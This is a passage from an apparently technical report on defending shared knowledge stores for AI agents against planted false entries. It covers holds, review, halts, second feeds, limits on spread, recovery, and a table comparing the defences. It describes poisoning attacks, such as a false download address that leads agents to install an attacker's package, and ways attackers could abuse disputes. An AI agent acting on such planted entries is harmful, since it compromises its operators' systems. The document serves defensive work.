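The hold also delays true entries. If the store receives a warning that version 4.2 has a serious security flaw, the 50 agents that look up the library that day won't see it. With one planted entry and 12 urgent warnings a year, the hold protects 40 agents from a false entry and leaves 600 without a timely warning. The hold is worthwhile only if acting on a false entry does at least 15 times as much damage as missing a warning for a day. That may be true if the false entry installs an attacker's program, since many security flaws go unexploited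 on their first day, but it probably isn't if attackers are already using the flaw.

An operator can avoid part of this drawback by splitting the warning in two. The operator lets the advice to stop using version 4.2 take effect at once, but holds back the recommended replacement until someone has confirmed it or the registry lists it. A false warning could then interrupt the agents' work but couldn't send them to a malicious package.

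Catching 80% of planted entries also requires enough reviewers. If 2,000 entries change every day and the reviewers can check 100, they see 5%. Extending the hold to 48 hours doesn't help, because another 2,000 changes arrive on the second day. The reviewers could start with entries that many agents read and fields that lead directly to an action, such as download addresses. The right to dispute also needs limits, or an attacker could object to every genuine security fix. Oracles require a deposit from anyone who disputes an answer. A company could instead accept objections only from named employees and record who made them.

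### Halts, second feeds and limits on one entry

Some price services publish nothing when the data look wrong. A store could likewise stop serving an entry that changes abruptly until a person approves the new value. A change in the download address is a better trigger than a change in the version number, since the address rarely changes and the attacker in the identity-client example has to change it. Projects sometimes move to a new address, so the rule would occasionally delay a genuine release. An attacker might also trigger it on purpose to keep agents on an old version with a known flaw.

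A second feed is a separate source that agents or the store can compare with the first, as the source code was in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' small test. The second feed needs its own write path. A nightly copy of the store doesn't count, because the next copy will include the false entry. Two databases run by different teams aren't enough either if both import from the same supplier.

An operator can also limit what agents may do based on a single entry. An agent might be free to try a new version in a test environment, but need a person's approval to put it into a product. The operator can also limit how many projects a new entry may change until someone confirms it, for example to five a day. If there are 100 projects and a curator finds a false entry after two days, it has affected 10 of them instead of all 100. A genuine upgrade that nobody confirms takes 20 days to reach them all.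 The limit works even against an attack that nobody foresaw, because nobody has to recognise the false entry at the start. The software that carries out the changes has to enforce this limit, since separate agents won't know how many projects the others have changed.

### Recovering from a false entry

A curator who finds a false entry can restore the store from a snapshot, a copy saved earlier. But the curator has to know when the attack happened, and restoring the store also removes any true information added since the snapshot. If 2,000 entries change every day, an attack on Monday morning that someone discovers on Friday morning puts about 8,000 changes in doubt. With good provenance, the curator can restore Sunday's snapshot and then reapply the changes that came through unaffected write paths. The snapshots need separate credentials, because an attacker who can alter them can put the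 false entry into the restored store.

The next task is to find which agents used the entry. This requires a log of every lookup that records the agent, the time, the exact version of the entry and what the agent did next. The version matters because an attacker may restore the true entry after a few hours, and a log with only the entry's name would not show which agents read the false version.

RAGForensics is for investigations that start from a wrong answer when nobody knows which entry caused it. According to *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), it searches repeatedly for the responsible texts once someone has detected an attack. It therefore can't find a falsehood that nobody has noticed.

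Agents may also have copied the false claim into other entries. If the store records what each agent read before writing, the curator can follow the links from version 99.0.1 to the upgrade log, the weekly summary and the rest. The links will usually flag too many entries. If an agent read 50 entries before writing a summary, the summary is suspect when any one of them is false, even if the agent ignored it. Hiding all the suspect entries and having agents rewrite them from clean records is safer than deleting them, but it takes time and computing power. The operator also has to clear any cached answers.

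None of this reverses what agents did outside the store. If an agent installed the attacker's package, the operator has to treat the machine as compromised and replace any passwords stored on it. An operator can rehearse the whole procedure by planting a harmless false entry and measuring how long it takes to find every copy and every agent that read it.

### The defences compared

In the table, "proved" means a theorem holds under stated conditions, "tested" means someone tried the defence in an experiment, and "proposed" means the case for the defence rests on reasoning or on experience with price oracles.

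| Defence | What it stops | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over separate documents | A minority of planted documents | Proved and tested | More computing and some lost accuracy |
| Counting copies once | One false claim that appears in many copies | Tested, but fails against separately written lies | Some true claims rejected |
| Detecting planted texts | Texts with recognisable features | Tested, with mixed results against attackers who know the method | Genuine documents removed |
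| Read-only access for agents | Changes through an agent's connection | Tested on one database | Agents can't add useful entries |
| Review before publication | False entries that a reviewer can recognise | Proposed | Staff time and delay |
| Signed provenance | Changes by someone without a key | Proposed | Managing keys and checking every edit |
| Information-flow control | Actions that use untrusted data directly | Proved for direct leaks of secrets, proposed for false entries | Legitimate tasks blocked |
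| 24-hour hold with disputes | False entries that someone notices within a day | Proposed | Late security warnings |
| Halt after an abrupt change | Unusual changes to stable fields | Proposed | Delayed genuine updates |
| Second feed | False entries in one source | Tested on a small scale | A second source to maintain and disagreements to investigate |
| Limits on one entry | Rapid spread of damage through a fleet | Proposed | Slower upgrades |
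| Snapshots, tracing and clearing copies | Continued harm after discovery | Tested in part | Storage, detailed logs and repeated work |
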